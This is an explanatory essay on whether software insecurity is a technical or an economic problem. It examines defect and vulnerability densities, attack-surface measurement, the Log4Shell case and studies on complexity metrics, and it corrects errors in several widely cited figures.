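# Software Complexity, Defect Density and Undecidability as Barriers to Security

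## What does it mean to say that insecurity is a technical problem?

Computer security means keeping computer systems from disclosing data, altering it or stopping work against the wishes of their owners and users. It involves hardware, networks and human habits, but much of the work concerns software, because a mistake in a program can let a stranger take control of a machine by sending it the right input. Software makers have been fixing such mistakes for decades, and attackers keep finding new ones.

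Specialists explain insecurity in two main ways. In the technical view, software is insecure because programs are so large and intricate that nobody can rid them of mistakes, and enlarging them adds more. In the economic view, the mistakes persist because those able to remove them do not pay for the damage. New liability laws could therefore make systems much safer with the knowledge engineers already have if the economic view is right, but laws and budgets will help only up to a point if the technical view is right.

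### A message that is too long

The function below, in the programming language C, copies a message into a buffer, a stretch of memory that the program sets aside to hold it.

```
void store(char *message) {
    char buffer[24];
    strcpy(buffer, message);
}
```

The buffer has room for 24 characters. The command `strcpy` copies text one character at a time until it reaches the zero that ends every piece of text in C, and it never checks whether the message fits. A message of 23 characters fits, with its closing zero in the last place. A message of 40 characters runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. Many machines keep the return address near the buffer. This is the place in the program where the processor resumes work when the function ends. A sender who knows the layout can write a message whose last characters replace that address, so that the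 processor jumps to instructions the sender has chosen. The function closely follows an example in *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE notes that such overflows generally crash the program and that attackers can often use them to run their own code.

The missing length check is a defect, or bug, which is a fault that makes a program behave in an unintended way on some input. A specification states precisely what a program must and must not do. For this function, it might require the function to copy any message of up to 23 characters, refuse any longer one, and write nothing outside the buffer. Specifications can also be wrong. *Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024), a classification of security bugs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts defects in the specification as bugs alongside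 defects in the code. If the specification had told the programmer to cut long messages off at 23 characters, a payment instruction might lose its last digits even though the function followed the specification exactly.

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to break a security rule, and an exploit is the input or procedure that does so, here the overlong message with the new address at its end. Not every defect is a vulnerability. The defect in `store` would be harmless if the program only ever passed it the names of weekdays, because no outsider could then make the buffer overflow. The CVE Program gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities their standard identification numbers, and its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) state that behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

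Now suppose the program's maker adds a contact form to its website and sends what visitors type to `store`. The function's code is the same, but its harmless defect is now a vulnerability because the attack surface has changed. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or extract data from it.

Bojanova describes a vulnerability as a chain of causes, which explains why some repairs are better than others. In this example, the chain starts with the missing check. The program's write position then moves beyond the buffer and the program writes there, causing an error that an attacker can turn into a failure, meaning a breach of a security requirement. Adding the check resolves the vulnerability, while intervening later in the chain only mitigates it. Some compilers, for instance, place a known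 value beside the buffer and have the program confirm, before the function ends, that nothing has overwritten it. This can stop an attacker from taking over the program, but the program usually shuts down when it detects the overwrite, so the attacker can still force it to stop running.

Engineers measure the size of software in thousands (KLOC) or millions (MLOC) of lines of source code. Defect density is the number of known defects per KLOC, and vulnerability density is the number of known vulnerabilities per KLOC or MLOC. Both measures include only known flaws because nobody can directly count residual defects, those still in a program after testing and release.

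### Three claims about software

With these terms the technical view comes down to three claims.

1. Residual defects scale with code size. Testing removes some of the defects that programmers introduce, and the number that remain grows with the number of lines, so large programs always keep some.
2. Correctness is undecidable in general. No algorithm can take any program and any specification and say correctly, in every case, whether the one meets the other, a consequence of Rice's theorem in the theory of computation.
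3. Attack surface grows with features. Each new function, option or connection tends to give outsiders another place to send input or take data out.

The technical explanations for insecurity need different kinds of support. Researchers have to count defects to determine whether they increase in proportion to code size, and published defect densities differ a good deal between programs. Undecidability has been proved, so people argue only about how much it matters for the programs that companies actually write. Adding features enlarges the attack surface almost by definition, but it is harder to say how much a larger surface increases the number of successful attacks.

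Early advocates of the technical view argued from experience of building and analysing systems, not from this mathematics. In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay mainly about productivity, Brooks (1986) separated the essential difficulty of software, which belongs to the thing programmers are trying to build, from accidental difficulty, which comes from the tools they happen to have. Writing a program in the processor's bits and registers is an accidental difficulty. High-level languages removed much of it by letting programmers write in terms closer to the problem, and Brooks reports that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Deciding exactly what a program should do in every circumstance is an essential difficulty, which a better language does not reduce. Unless accidental work takes up more than nine-tenths of all effort, eliminating it cannot make programmers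 ten times as productive, and Brooks thought that most of the effort had already become essential.

Complexity bears more on security than the other difficulties that Brooks considered essential to software. Many parts of a building or a car repeat, but programmers who notice two similar pieces of code merge them into one. A larger program therefore has more distinct parts, and these interact. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, which gives some idea of why Brooks held that complexity grows much faster than size. Nobody can list all the states such a program can enter, let alone understand them. Brooks wrote, without offering measurements, that some of the states nobody has visualised are "security trapdoors".

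The function `store` fits Brooks's scheme awkwardly. By his distinction the overflow, one of the most notorious kinds of vulnerability, is an accidental difficulty, the kind he thought tools could remove. MITRE points out that languages such as Java and Perl, which manage memory themselves, are not subject to buffer overflows, although a program in such a language can still call C code that is. Whatever the language, someone must still decide whether the program should refuse a long message, shorten it or make room for it, and who should be told.

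The security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999), in *A Plea for Simplicity*, called complexity the worst enemy of security, because every option, function, interface and interaction is one more thing that an analyst has to examine. This includes programs that nobody had thought of as security products. Microsoft Word and Excel had to be secure because macro viruses spread through the small programs inside documents, and a rogue printer driver could compromise Windows NT. Schneier also argued that testing suits security badly, because a tester can check that a product does what it should, while security requires that certain things never happen. Testing cannot show that no flaws are left, but his conclusion that no amount of beta testing can uncover a security flaw goes too far, since testers regularly find them. Schneier and Vance (2025), in *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*, restated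 the principle, saying that complex systems are easier to attack and harder to secure.

In the 1999 essay, Schneier blamed insecurity on both complexity and the lack of liability for insecure software, which he said gave makers a reason to sell the lowest quality the market would bear.

### The incentive explanation

The rival view, which Anderson (2001) defended in *Why Information Security is Hard*, is that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to missing technology. Anderson began with fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and even spent less on security.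 Anderson found that incentives also weaken software security. The first product to win a market tends to keep it, so a company does better to ship early, repair later, and leave out protections that would annoy the developers whose applications it needs. Buyers will not pay extra for secure products because they cannot tell them from insecure ones. Computer owners who would spend $100 to protect their own machines would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon. These choices are sensible given who bears the loss, and do not come from stupidity or a lack of technical knowledge. In a later survey, *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore made the milder claim that incentives are becoming as important to dependability as technical design.

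### Three strengths of "intrinsic"

The claim that insecurity is intrinsic to software may mean any of three things. The weakest version is that removing defects is expensive in practice, so makers with ordinary budgets and methods leave many behind. A stronger version is that a maker could not remove every defect even by spending everything the product could earn. The strongest is that software without defects is impossible in principle, however much anyone spends.

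Evidence for the mild meaning is easy to gather, because almost any large product has a list of repaired defects. But the makers of those products worked under the incentives that Anderson describes, so the defects show what companies get for the effort they choose to make, not what they would get for ten times the effort. Supporting the claim about feasible prices requires evidence of makers who tried very hard and still failed. Even that evidence would apply only to the tools they had, because better tools could lower the price.

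Security failures, however many or expensive, cannot prove that security is impossible. That would take a theorem, and the undecidability theorem rules out only a single procedure that decides correctness for every program. It does not determine how hard a particular program is to check. Once `store` has a length check, for example, a competent reader can confirm in a minute that it no longer writes outside its buffer. Correctness would remain undecidable in general even if every program on sale were flawless, because programmers might have written only programs that are easy to check. Undecidability by itself therefore does not show that security is expensive.

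### A defender with every advantage

Insecurity is a technical problem to the extent that even a fully motivated and well-funded defender could not prevent it. Failures that such a defender could prevent are economic problems, caused by incentives.

Anderson, a critic of purely technical explanations, made one of the best arguments that a technical problem remains. He imagined a program of 35 million lines and assumed, for the sake of argument, that it had a million defects, about 29 per KLOC. Each defect appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. A part-time attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one defect a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of people with doctorates and 10 million hours of testing a year, ten thousand times the attacker's effort. Anderson says the defender will find 100,000 defects in a year and so have a 10 per cent chance of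 having found the attacker's. The rates he states give 10,000 defects and 1 per cent, which makes the defender's position worse than he says. The chance of having found a given defect after T hours of testing is 1 − e^(−T/M), where M is the average time a defect takes to appear. To be 99 per cent sure of having found the attacker's defect, the defender would need 4.6 billion hours of testing, or 460 years at that rate.

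The model assumes that all defects are equally hard to find and that the two sides search independently. In a real program some defects are easy to find, and both sides find those early, so the defender would do somewhat better. Anderson considered three things that might remove the attacker's advantage. Only one defect in a hundred might matter for security, but the attacker would then need a hundred helpers, which still takes far less effort than the defence. One change might remove a whole class of defects, as a new compiler might for overflows like the one in `store`. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its defects. He thought this would work but did not expect it soon, because it would make life harder for application developers, and the platform's owner would lose customers as a result.

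This last obstacle is an incentive. The defender in the story fails because he may only test and patch a product that someone else designed to please other people. If he had authority over the design, it would no longer follow that he must lose. The test therefore has to specify what the defender may change, and a barrier counts as technical only if it remains when he may change everything.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, comes closer to that position than most organisations. Its April 2026 *The zero-days are numbered* (zero-days are vulnerabilities that a maker has had no time to fix) acknowledges that people in the industry had long regarded eliminating exploits as "an unrealistic goal". Mozilla aimed instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford one. Though motivated to defend its browser, it could not stop everything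 to rewrite decades of C++ code in Rust, a safer language, and Rust would have prevented only certain classes of vulnerability anyway.

The same post announced fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and ended by claiming that defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". The number found is weak evidence of how many remain, so the claim is a forecast. It concerns only the cost of finding defects, a barrier that better tools can lower. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write fixes and get them to users quickly.

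Mozilla's confidence rests on Firefox having been designed in modules so that humans can reason about whether it is correct. By contrast, a trained neural network gets its behaviour from millions or billions of numbers that no one wrote and an automatic process adjusted. It therefore matters a great deal whether more money and better motives could make such a network secure, or whether there is a limit that neither can remove.

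## How many defects does software contain, and how many are security holes?

We can only estimate how many residual defects a large product contains, usually by multiplying its number of lines by a defect density taken from other software. Quoted densities range from almost zero to 75 defects per KLOC. Programs do differ in quality, but the counts also cover different things at different stages of development, and some of the most repeated figures have no checkable source.

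### What the best-known figures counted

Many quoted defect rates trace back to *Code Complete*, a programming manual by Steve McConnell. The widely copied industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of delivered code (KLOC) appears in the blog post *Bugs per lines of code* (2007), in a summary by Vinnie Murdico, who sold defect-tracking software. Bugayenko's lecture slides, *Defects Density*, quote the book's 2004 edition, which gives a range of 1 to 25. McConnell adds that software with a tenth as many errors is rare. He also says that projects with ten times as many tend to go unreported, probably because nobody finishes them, so his average leaves out the worst projects.

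Both versions also give Microsoft's defect density as 10 to 20 per KLOC during in-house testing and 0.5 in the released product. Testing and review had removed at least 95 per cent of the defects that testers saw, so applying the testing figure to a released product overstates its defects at least twentyfold.

Defect counts from earlier in development are higher still. According to *Are You a Superprogrammer?*, an essay for engineers, programmers introduce 120.8 defects per KLOC on average. Reaching Microsoft's level of 0.5 means removing 99.6 per cent of them. eWeek, drawing on the software analyst Capers Jones, reported that formal inspections catch about 65 per cent of defects on average, and that most forms of testing catch under 30 per cent. If every round of testing removed 30 per cent of the remaining defects, reaching Microsoft's level would take one inspection and thirteen rounds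 of testing.

Harlan Mills of IBM developed the Cleanroom method to keep defects out of software from the start. Programmers argue that their code is correct before anyone runs it, and a separate team then tests it on inputs that resemble normal use to estimate how long it will run between failures. Richard Cobb and Mills, in a 1990 article that Bugayenko quotes, wrote that these statistics remained valid with up to five fixes per KLOC, when ordinary development often needed 20 to 60. That range can't be compared directly with McConnell's older range of 15 to 50, because Cobb and Mills counted defects that programmers had corrected, while McConnell counted defects that customers received. According to Murdico's summary, Cleanroom's best results were 3 defects per KLOC in testing and 0.1 in released code.

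The Space Shuttle's flight software did better than that. It had about 420,000 lines, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), and crews had never needed its separate backup system. Fishman (1996), in the magazine article *They Write the Right Stuff*, reported one error in each of the last three versions and 17 in the last eleven versions together. One error in 420,000 lines is about 0.0024 per KLOC, roughly 200 times fewer than in Microsoft's released products. Fishman also called the software bug-free, which contradicts his own figures, and Murdico's summary gives zero defects in 500,000 lines. Fishman put the errors in commercial programs of equivalent complexity at 5,000, or 12 per KLOC. At Microsoft's density, a program of 420,000 lines would have 210.

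Most companies keep their defect densities private. According to *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, an online account from the 1990s, published figures usually describe anonymous firms, and outsiders cannot verify them. The account still gives a post-release average of 5 to 10 known defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC) in the United States and Europe. The average is generally below 4 in Japan, though perhaps only the best companies there reported.

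### Figures without a source

In *Toward More Reliable Software*, Minasi (1999) wrote that commercial software averages 15 bugs per thousand lines of code (KLOC), an old statistic he was recalling from memory. He applied it to 40 million lines and predicted 600,000 bugs in Windows 2000. eWeek printed 20 to 30 per KLOC and credited the Sustainable Computing Consortium, but named no document. In *Code Complexity vs. Security*, athena (2004), a pseudonymous contributor to a security mailing list, guessed that a book's estimate of 5 to 50 per KLOC came from "an IBM study somewhere". The contributor also recalled a company's marketing that cited an IBM study for one bug per 1,500 lines, or about 0.7 per KLOC.

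The operating-systems researcher Andrew Tanenbaum used a range of 10 to 75 bugs per KLOC in a talk, according to Computerwoche's *Tanenbaum outlines his vision for a grandma-proof OS*. Two university teaching slides give similar figures without references. One, headed *Software Engineering*, gives 25 bugs per KLOC for standard software and 2 for good software. The other, from Lumetta and Roy Choudhury's *Like All Software, Operating Systems Have Bugs* (2022), gives one bug in every 100 to 1,000 lines. These figures are roughly similar to McConnell's, but they do not confirm his range, because the people using them may have been repeating it.

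### Density measures searching as well as quality

Known defects are only a lower bound on all defects, and the bound rises when people search harder. A program with no known defects may be excellent, or its testers may not have looked very hard. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* cites a 1991 article about several Hewlett-Packard systems that had no known defects after release, but nobody had ever used them. The engineering standards body IEEE advises managers who see an unusually low defect density to check the inspection process before they credit the programmers. In April 2026, Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which raised the count of known vulnerabilities although the code was no worse than it had been the month before.

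The choice of tool can affect the measured density of vulnerabilities as much as the effort spent looking for them. In *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security*, Doyle and Walden examined weekly versions of 14 open-source web applications from 2006 to 2010 with a static analyser, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Their new version of the analyser recognised 73 types of vulnerability in PHP code, up from 13 in their earlier study of the same applications. They also stopped counting declarations and lines containing only a brace as lines of code. Both changes raised the measured density. The analyser flagged about ten times as many vulnerabilities as people had reported for these applications, partly because the rules for public reports merge flaws of the same type into one entry, and partly because some of its warnings were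 false. The densities that the company Coverity has published for open-source projects likewise depend on what its own analyser flags.

Organisations also disagree on what a defect is. Some count only failures after release, some count every known fault, and others start counting at an arbitrary point in development. Bugayenko lists between 40 and 68 "issues" per KLOC for five of his own projects and 227 for a style sheet of about 1 KLOC. These issues can be feature requests or questions as well as defects, so the numbers are not comparable with McConnell's.

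The line of code is an equally loose unit. Different counting rules for the same language can change a program's length by a factor of up to five. Jones (2021), in *Software Quality Metrics*, calls the measure hazardous because it ignores fixed costs, such as working out the requirements, which a team must do however few lines it writes. Suppose a programmer replaces 1,000 lines containing ten defects with 400 lines in a terser language containing six. Users are better off, but the defect density rises from 10 to 15 per KLOC. Jones prefers to divide by function points, which measure what a program does for its users, and to track the share of defects that a maker removes before release.

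### The share that attackers can use

Most defects are useless to attackers. Anderson assumed that one in a hundred might matter for security, and Gary McGraw, another security specialist, assumed one in twenty. Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray (2005), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, tried to replace these assumptions with data from seven operating systems. They divided the number of vulnerabilities known as of about January 2005 by the number of known defects.

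| System | Size (MLOC) | Known defects | Defects per KLOC | Known vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per MLOC | Vulnerabilities as share of defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 15 | 5,000 | 0.33 | 50 | 3.3 | 1.00% |
| Windows 98 | 18 | 10,000 | 0.56 | 66 | 3.7 | 0.66% |
| Windows NT 4.0 | 16 | 10,000 | 0.63 | 179 | 11.2 | 1.79% |
| Windows 2000 | 35 | 63,000 | 1.80 | 170 | 4.9 | 0.27% |
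| Windows XP | 40 | 106,500 | 2.66 | 88 | 2.2 | 0.08% |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 17 | 2,096 | 0.12 | 118 | 6.9 | 5.63% |
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | 30 | 3,779 | 0.13 | 164 | 5.5 | 4.34% |

They concluded that security holes often make up between 1 and 5 per cent of defects. But only three of the seven systems fall in that range, and the defect counts for Windows are weak evidence.

Alhazmi and colleagues took their bug count for Windows XP from an article on Low End Mac, a website for Macintosh users. *Windows XP Beta 2* (Rodrigues, 2001) is dated 1 April 2001 and congratulates Microsoft on adding only 43,500 bugs to XP, after 53,000 in Windows 2000. It belongs to a series that the site introduces, in *High End Mac* (2001), as its April Fools parody. The researchers mistook the number for a count from the beta, a trial version for testers. They warned against comparing it with the other figures in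 the table, but it should not be in the table at all because it comes from a parody.

The article also contains the table's 10,000 defects for NT 4.0 and 63,000 for Windows 2000. The 63,000, at least, has an independent origin, a Microsoft memo about "potential known defects" that leaked in February 2000. BetaNews' *Microsoft Rushing to Clean Up the Code* (2000) reported that these ranged from forgotten bugs to notes about how a feature was supposed to work. Maunder (2000), in *63 000 bugs in Windows 2000*, passed on a breakdown: 21,000 postponed problems, some of them only feature requests; 27,000 programmers' comments marking unfinished work; and 65,000 potential issues, of which 28,000 were probably real. These do not add up to 63,000 in any obvious way. If Windows 2000 had 28,000 defects instead, its density would be 0.8 per KLOC, and the share of defects that are vulnerabilities would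 rise from 0.27 to 0.6 per cent.

The sizes are uncertain too. Windows 95 has 15 million lines in the table, 11 million in the lecture notes *Basic Computer Notions Software*, and fewer than five million in a press comment reproduced by Webster (1998) in *PC Magazine*. The same comment gave it just over 3,000 bugs. A different size changes both densities but not the share of defects that are security holes. Changing the bug count from 5,000 to 3,000 raises that share from 1.0 to 1.7 per cent.

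Red Hat's high percentages probably reflect its low recorded defect density more than its number of vulnerabilities. Red Hat Linux 7.1 had less than twice as many known vulnerabilities per line as Windows 95, but its recorded defect density was less than half as high, so the share of its defects that were vulnerabilities was more than four times as large. The Linux counts also came from a public bug database, while the Windows counts came from scattered reports.

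The researchers offer a reason why the share might really differ between systems. NT 4.0 was made for servers, so more of its code handled requests from outside. They thought much of the code added in Windows 2000 did not handle such requests, and that this kept the share low in Windows 2000.

Vulnerability counts are also lower bounds. Discoveries in Windows 98 slowed, then picked up after the release of Windows XP, apparently because people examining XP found flaws in code that the two systems shared. Alhazmi and colleagues modelled discovery with the equation dy/dt = Ay(B − y), where y is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, B is the total in the system and A is a constant. In this model, discoveries speed up as a system becomes popular and slow down as the undiscovered flaws run out. The curve fitted all seven systems well, but it gave no usable estimate of the flaws left to find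 in XP or Red Hat Linux 7.1. The fitted totals were 88 for XP and 164 for Red Hat, exactly the numbers already known, although the researchers expected both counts to rise significantly.

Counting with a scanner produces much larger numbers. In 2010 the web applications that Doyle and Walden studied had almost 20 flagged vulnerabilities per KLOC, about 1,800 times the density of reported vulnerabilities in Windows NT 4.0. Web applications may well be worse than operating systems, but the two densities aren't directly comparable, because one counts warnings from an analyser and the other counts publicly reported vulnerabilities.

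### A program of ten million lines

At Microsoft's density of 0.5 residual defects per KLOC, a product of 10 MLOC (10,000 KLOC) would contain 5,000 defects. If 1 to 5 per cent of those are vulnerabilities, the product has 50 to 250 vulnerabilities. The table below changes only the defect density.

| Source of the density | Defects per KLOC | Defects in 10 MLOC | Vulnerabilities at 1% | Vulnerabilities at 5% |
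|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle software, latest versions | 0.0024 | 24 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Cleanroom, best released code | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Microsoft, released products | 0.5 | 5,000 | 50 | 250 |
| *Code Complete* (2004), low end | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 500 |
| *Code Complete* (2004), high end | 25 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 12,500 |

The estimate ranges from less than one vulnerability to 12,500, and defect density accounts for nearly all of the difference. The share of defects that are vulnerabilities matters less: with 5,000 defects, the lowest share in the operating-system data, excluding XP, gives about 14 vulnerabilities and the highest gives 282. A stricter way of counting lines might reduce the 10 MLOC to 2 MLOC, and the estimate would then fall to between 10 and 50 unless someone also adjusted the density to match.

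Vulnerabilities can also be estimated directly from code size, without estimating defects first. The seven operating systems had between 2.2 and 11.2 known vulnerabilities per MLOC, so a similar system of 10 MLOC would have 22 to 112 known vulnerabilities after a few years on the market, plus those not yet found. This roughly agrees with the earlier estimate of 50 to 250. But the two estimates are not independent, because the figure of 1 to 5 per cent for the share of defects that are vulnerabilities comes partly from the same table.

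### Is the density constant?

If defect density were the same everywhere, defects would grow in proportion to code, as the first claim of the technical view holds. Some evidence supports this. Red Hat Linux grew from 17 to 30 MLOC between versions 6.2 and 7.1, while its known defect density barely changed, from 0.123 to 0.126 per KLOC, though the two releases came from one maker within about a year and shared much of their code. Doyle and Walden also found a roughly linear relation between application size and the number of flagged vulnerabilities. A company that doubled its code and changed nothing else would probably have about twice as many defects.

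Defect and vulnerability densities vary between projects and can fall over time. Between 2006 and 2010, the code of the 14 web applications grew by 73 per cent, but the number of flagged vulnerabilities grew by only 23 per cent. At the end of that period, the applications ranged from 2.7 to 206 flagged vulnerabilities per KLOC. Motorola's projects had between 1 and 6 defects per KLOC in 1990, and by 1992 the figure was falling sharply under a programme with a target of 0.0034.

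Defect density also varies within a single product. Users reported 481 faults in a year in one commercial system of 1.7 MLOC, about 0.3 per KLOC, but 80 of them were in its smallest subsystem, which had 4 KLOC and so 20 faults per KLOC. An IBM quality programme identified 31 of the 425 classes (code units) in the IMS system as error-prone. McConnell uses this case in O'Reilly's *Typical Errors* to warn readers against assuming that defects are evenly spread.

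Several researchers have found that defect density falls as modules get larger. Victor Basili and Barry Perricone reported in 1984 that larger modules were less error-prone, which surprised them. Güneş Koru and colleagues found in Mozilla, Eclipse and two other products that defects increased with the size of a class, but more slowly than the size did. One possible reason is that every module, however short, brings some defects in the way it connects to the others, and a small module has few lines to spread them over. If density were constant, it would not depend on how the code was divided into files, and predicting the number of defects would only require multiplying density by size. Yet Xiao Yu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the prediction problem was "far from being solved".

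The usual figure for defects per thousand lines is therefore an average over practices whose defect rates differ by several orders of magnitude. It is a reasonable planning figure for a company that has measured its own code and intends to keep working the same way, but it doesn't show what a more determined maker could achieve. The weaker claim that large programs keep some defects is much better supported, since even the Shuttle's programmers had about one error per version. Reaching that low density also took many people. Fishman counted 260 working on 420,000 lines, and at that ratio a program of 10 MLOC would need about 6,200.

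## Do more features and more complexity make software less secure?

Adding a contact form turned the harmless defect in `store` into a vulnerability. The third claim of the technical view is that new features generally have this effect. To test this claim, researchers needed a way to measure how exposed a system is to outsiders.

### Measuring an attack surface

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned this idea into a systematic method, which counts three kinds of resource:

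- entry and exit points, the functions that receive data from outside the system or send data out
- channels, such as the network connections on which a server listens
- untrusted data items, mostly files that both the system and an outsider can read or write

Each resource's score is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to access it. An attacker who hijacks a function gains its privileges, so the researchers assigned a damage potential of 5 to a function running as root, the account that controls the whole machine, and 3 to one running with an ordinary user's rights. The effort is 1 if anyone can reach the function and 3 if the attacker must log in. The system's measure is three separate sums, one for each kind of resource.

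Suppose a small message server has six functions that run as root and that anyone can reach, because they handle the login. Another twelve run with an ordinary user's rights and work only after login. The functions add up to 6 × 5/1 + 12 × 3/3 = 42. The server listens on one channel open to everyone, which counts as 1. Five of its files can be opened only by root and count as 1/5 each, and two can be opened by every user of the machine and count as 1 each, for a total of 3. The attack surface is (42, 1, 3).

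The owner now adds a contact form that strangers can use. It consists of four functions running as root, a second open channel, and one more file that every user can open. The functions add 4 × 5/1 = 20, and the attack surface becomes (62, 2, 4). The score for functions rises by almost half, although the four functions might add only 1 or 2 per cent to the code.

The researchers measured two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, each with about 33,000 or 34,000 lines of relevant C code. Cyrus had an extra open channel that let users edit their mail filters, which raised its channel score to 3.25, compared with 2.25 for Courier. Cyrus also supported anonymous users, and the functions they could reach contributed 140 points to its function score of 384. Logged-in users probably called the same functions, so supporting anonymous users would have added little code. Courier had no anonymous users but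 had a higher function score because many of its functions ran as root. Courier's published total is 522, although its terms add up to 474.

The weights are judgements, and they can change which system scores higher. The researchers also compared two file-transfer servers with 107 and 109 entry and exit points, and changing the weights reversed their order. Courier and Cyrus, with 239 and 147 points, kept the same order under almost any weights. The researchers warn that the measure does not reflect code quality. A system with a large attack surface may have few vulnerabilities, but an attacker will probably need less effort to exploit them and will do more damage. The researchers tested their method with a survey of 20 system administrators and an analysis of Microsoft's security bulletins, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of break-ins at servers with high and low scores.

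### Why risk might grow faster than code

The metric adds up resources one at a time, so it misses dangers that arise only when two features work together. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features, because n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A developer who doubles the code and goes from 20 features to 40 has 780 pairs to check instead of 190. If one pair in a thousand were dangerous, a program with 20 features would have a 17 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a program with 100 features would contain about five.

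This calculation assumes that any feature can affect any other. Designers can prevent that by dividing a program into modules that exchange data only in a few fixed ways. If each feature could affect only five others, 20 features would form 50 pairs and 40 would form 100, so the number of pairs would grow only as fast as the code. The formula gives an upper limit for pairs, and how close a program comes to it depends on the program's structure. However, some dangers need three features at once, and 100 features can form 161,700 groups of three.

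### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021, arose from such a group. Log4j is a free library of ready-made code that Java programs use to record what they are doing. Its messages can contain lookups, which Log4j replaces with values. Semgrep's *Understanding and mitigating the Log4Shell vulnerability* (2021) gives the example `${java:version}`, which inserts the current Java version.

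In 2013 the Log4j team added a lookup feature that used JNDI, a part of Java that fetches data and objects by name from other services. According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, a member of the public contributed the feature to make storing and retrieving data easier, and the team accepted it through its standard process. JNDI could connect to directory servers using the LDAP protocol and load program code from them.

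An attacker could exploit this by typing a lookup with the address of his own directory server into any field that a program logged, such as a user name. Log4j treated text from visitors like text from the programmer, so it carried out the lookup. JNDI then loaded code from the attacker's server and ran it. The official warning, *CVE-2021-44228* (Goers, 2021), rated the flaw critical and listed versions up to 2.14.1 as affected.

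The Apache Software Foundation, the charity that supports Log4j, blamed the flaw on a combination of "intentionally designed features (as opposed to mistakes or bugs)". This is a little generous, because carrying out commands in text from strangers is a mistake in the specification, even if the code follows it perfectly. But the mistake was hard to see in any one component. JNDI was about six years older than Log4j, and its designers could not have known that a logging library would pass it such text. A speaker at the Black Hat security conference in 2016 advised against doing what Log4j did, but the advice never reached Log4j's maintainers. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021, eight years after Log4j added the feature.

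Manadhata and colleagues' method could easily have missed the Log4j flaw too. They treat a function that writes to a log as an exit point, but in Log4j it was also an entry point because it could fetch data from another machine. They found channels by watching a server run, and Log4j opened this connection only when a message contained a lookup for remote data.

The repair consisted largely of removing features. Log4j 2.15.0 turned off message lookups by default, but the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* records that this fix was incomplete in some unusual configurations. Version 2.16.0 removed message lookups altogether and turned JNDI off by default, according to SolarWinds' *JNDI Lookup Functionality Associated with Log4j Vulnerability*. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the flaw, about 16 years of work for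 one person. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, though it also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted.

### Does complexity predict vulnerabilities?

Log4Shell is a single case, remembered because it was so serious. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, by Shin, Meneely and colleagues, studied the Firefox browser and the version of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, each over two million lines long, to find out whether complex code is generally less secure. It counted a file as vulnerable if its developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release, which was true of less than 1.4 per cent of files.

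They calculated 28 measures for each file. Some described its complexity, such as its length, number of branches and links to other files. Others described churn, meaning how often and how much programmers had changed the file, or developer activity, such as how many people had worked on it. A statistical model using all three types found over 80 per cent of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25 per cent of the others.

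Those rates are less useful than they sound because vulnerable files are rare. Of 1,000 files, at most 14 would be vulnerable, and the model would find about 11 of them. It might also flag almost 250 of the 986 others, so fewer than one in twenty flagged files would have a known vulnerability. In one set of Firefox releases, the model selected 2,640 files for inspection, which would take an engineer more than seven years at one file a day.

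Complexity was the weakest of the three types of measure. Models that used it alone found 76 to 86 per cent of the vulnerable Firefox files, but they mostly flagged the longest files, which together contained 74 to 85 per cent of all the code. Compared with reading code chosen at random, using these models to find the same number of vulnerabilities saved at most 7 per cent of the reading, and for one set of releases it required 3 per cent more. Models using churn or developer activity saved between 16 and 42 per cent in Firefox, so a file's history provided useful information that its length did not.

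Churn may also be the measure most closely related to adding features, of those studied, since programmers must write or change code to add one. But they also change code to repair or tidy it, and the study did not separate these reasons.

Walden, Doyle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about complexity by a different method in *Security of Open Source Web Applications*. Doyle and Walden later repeated this study of 14 PHP web applications with a newer analyser. The researchers compared the density of flagged vulnerabilities, which removes the effect of size if vulnerabilities grow in proportion to code, with cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function) and with how deeply loops and conditions were nested. The strongest correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Squaring it suggests that complexity accounts for about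 a tenth of the variation in vulnerability density.

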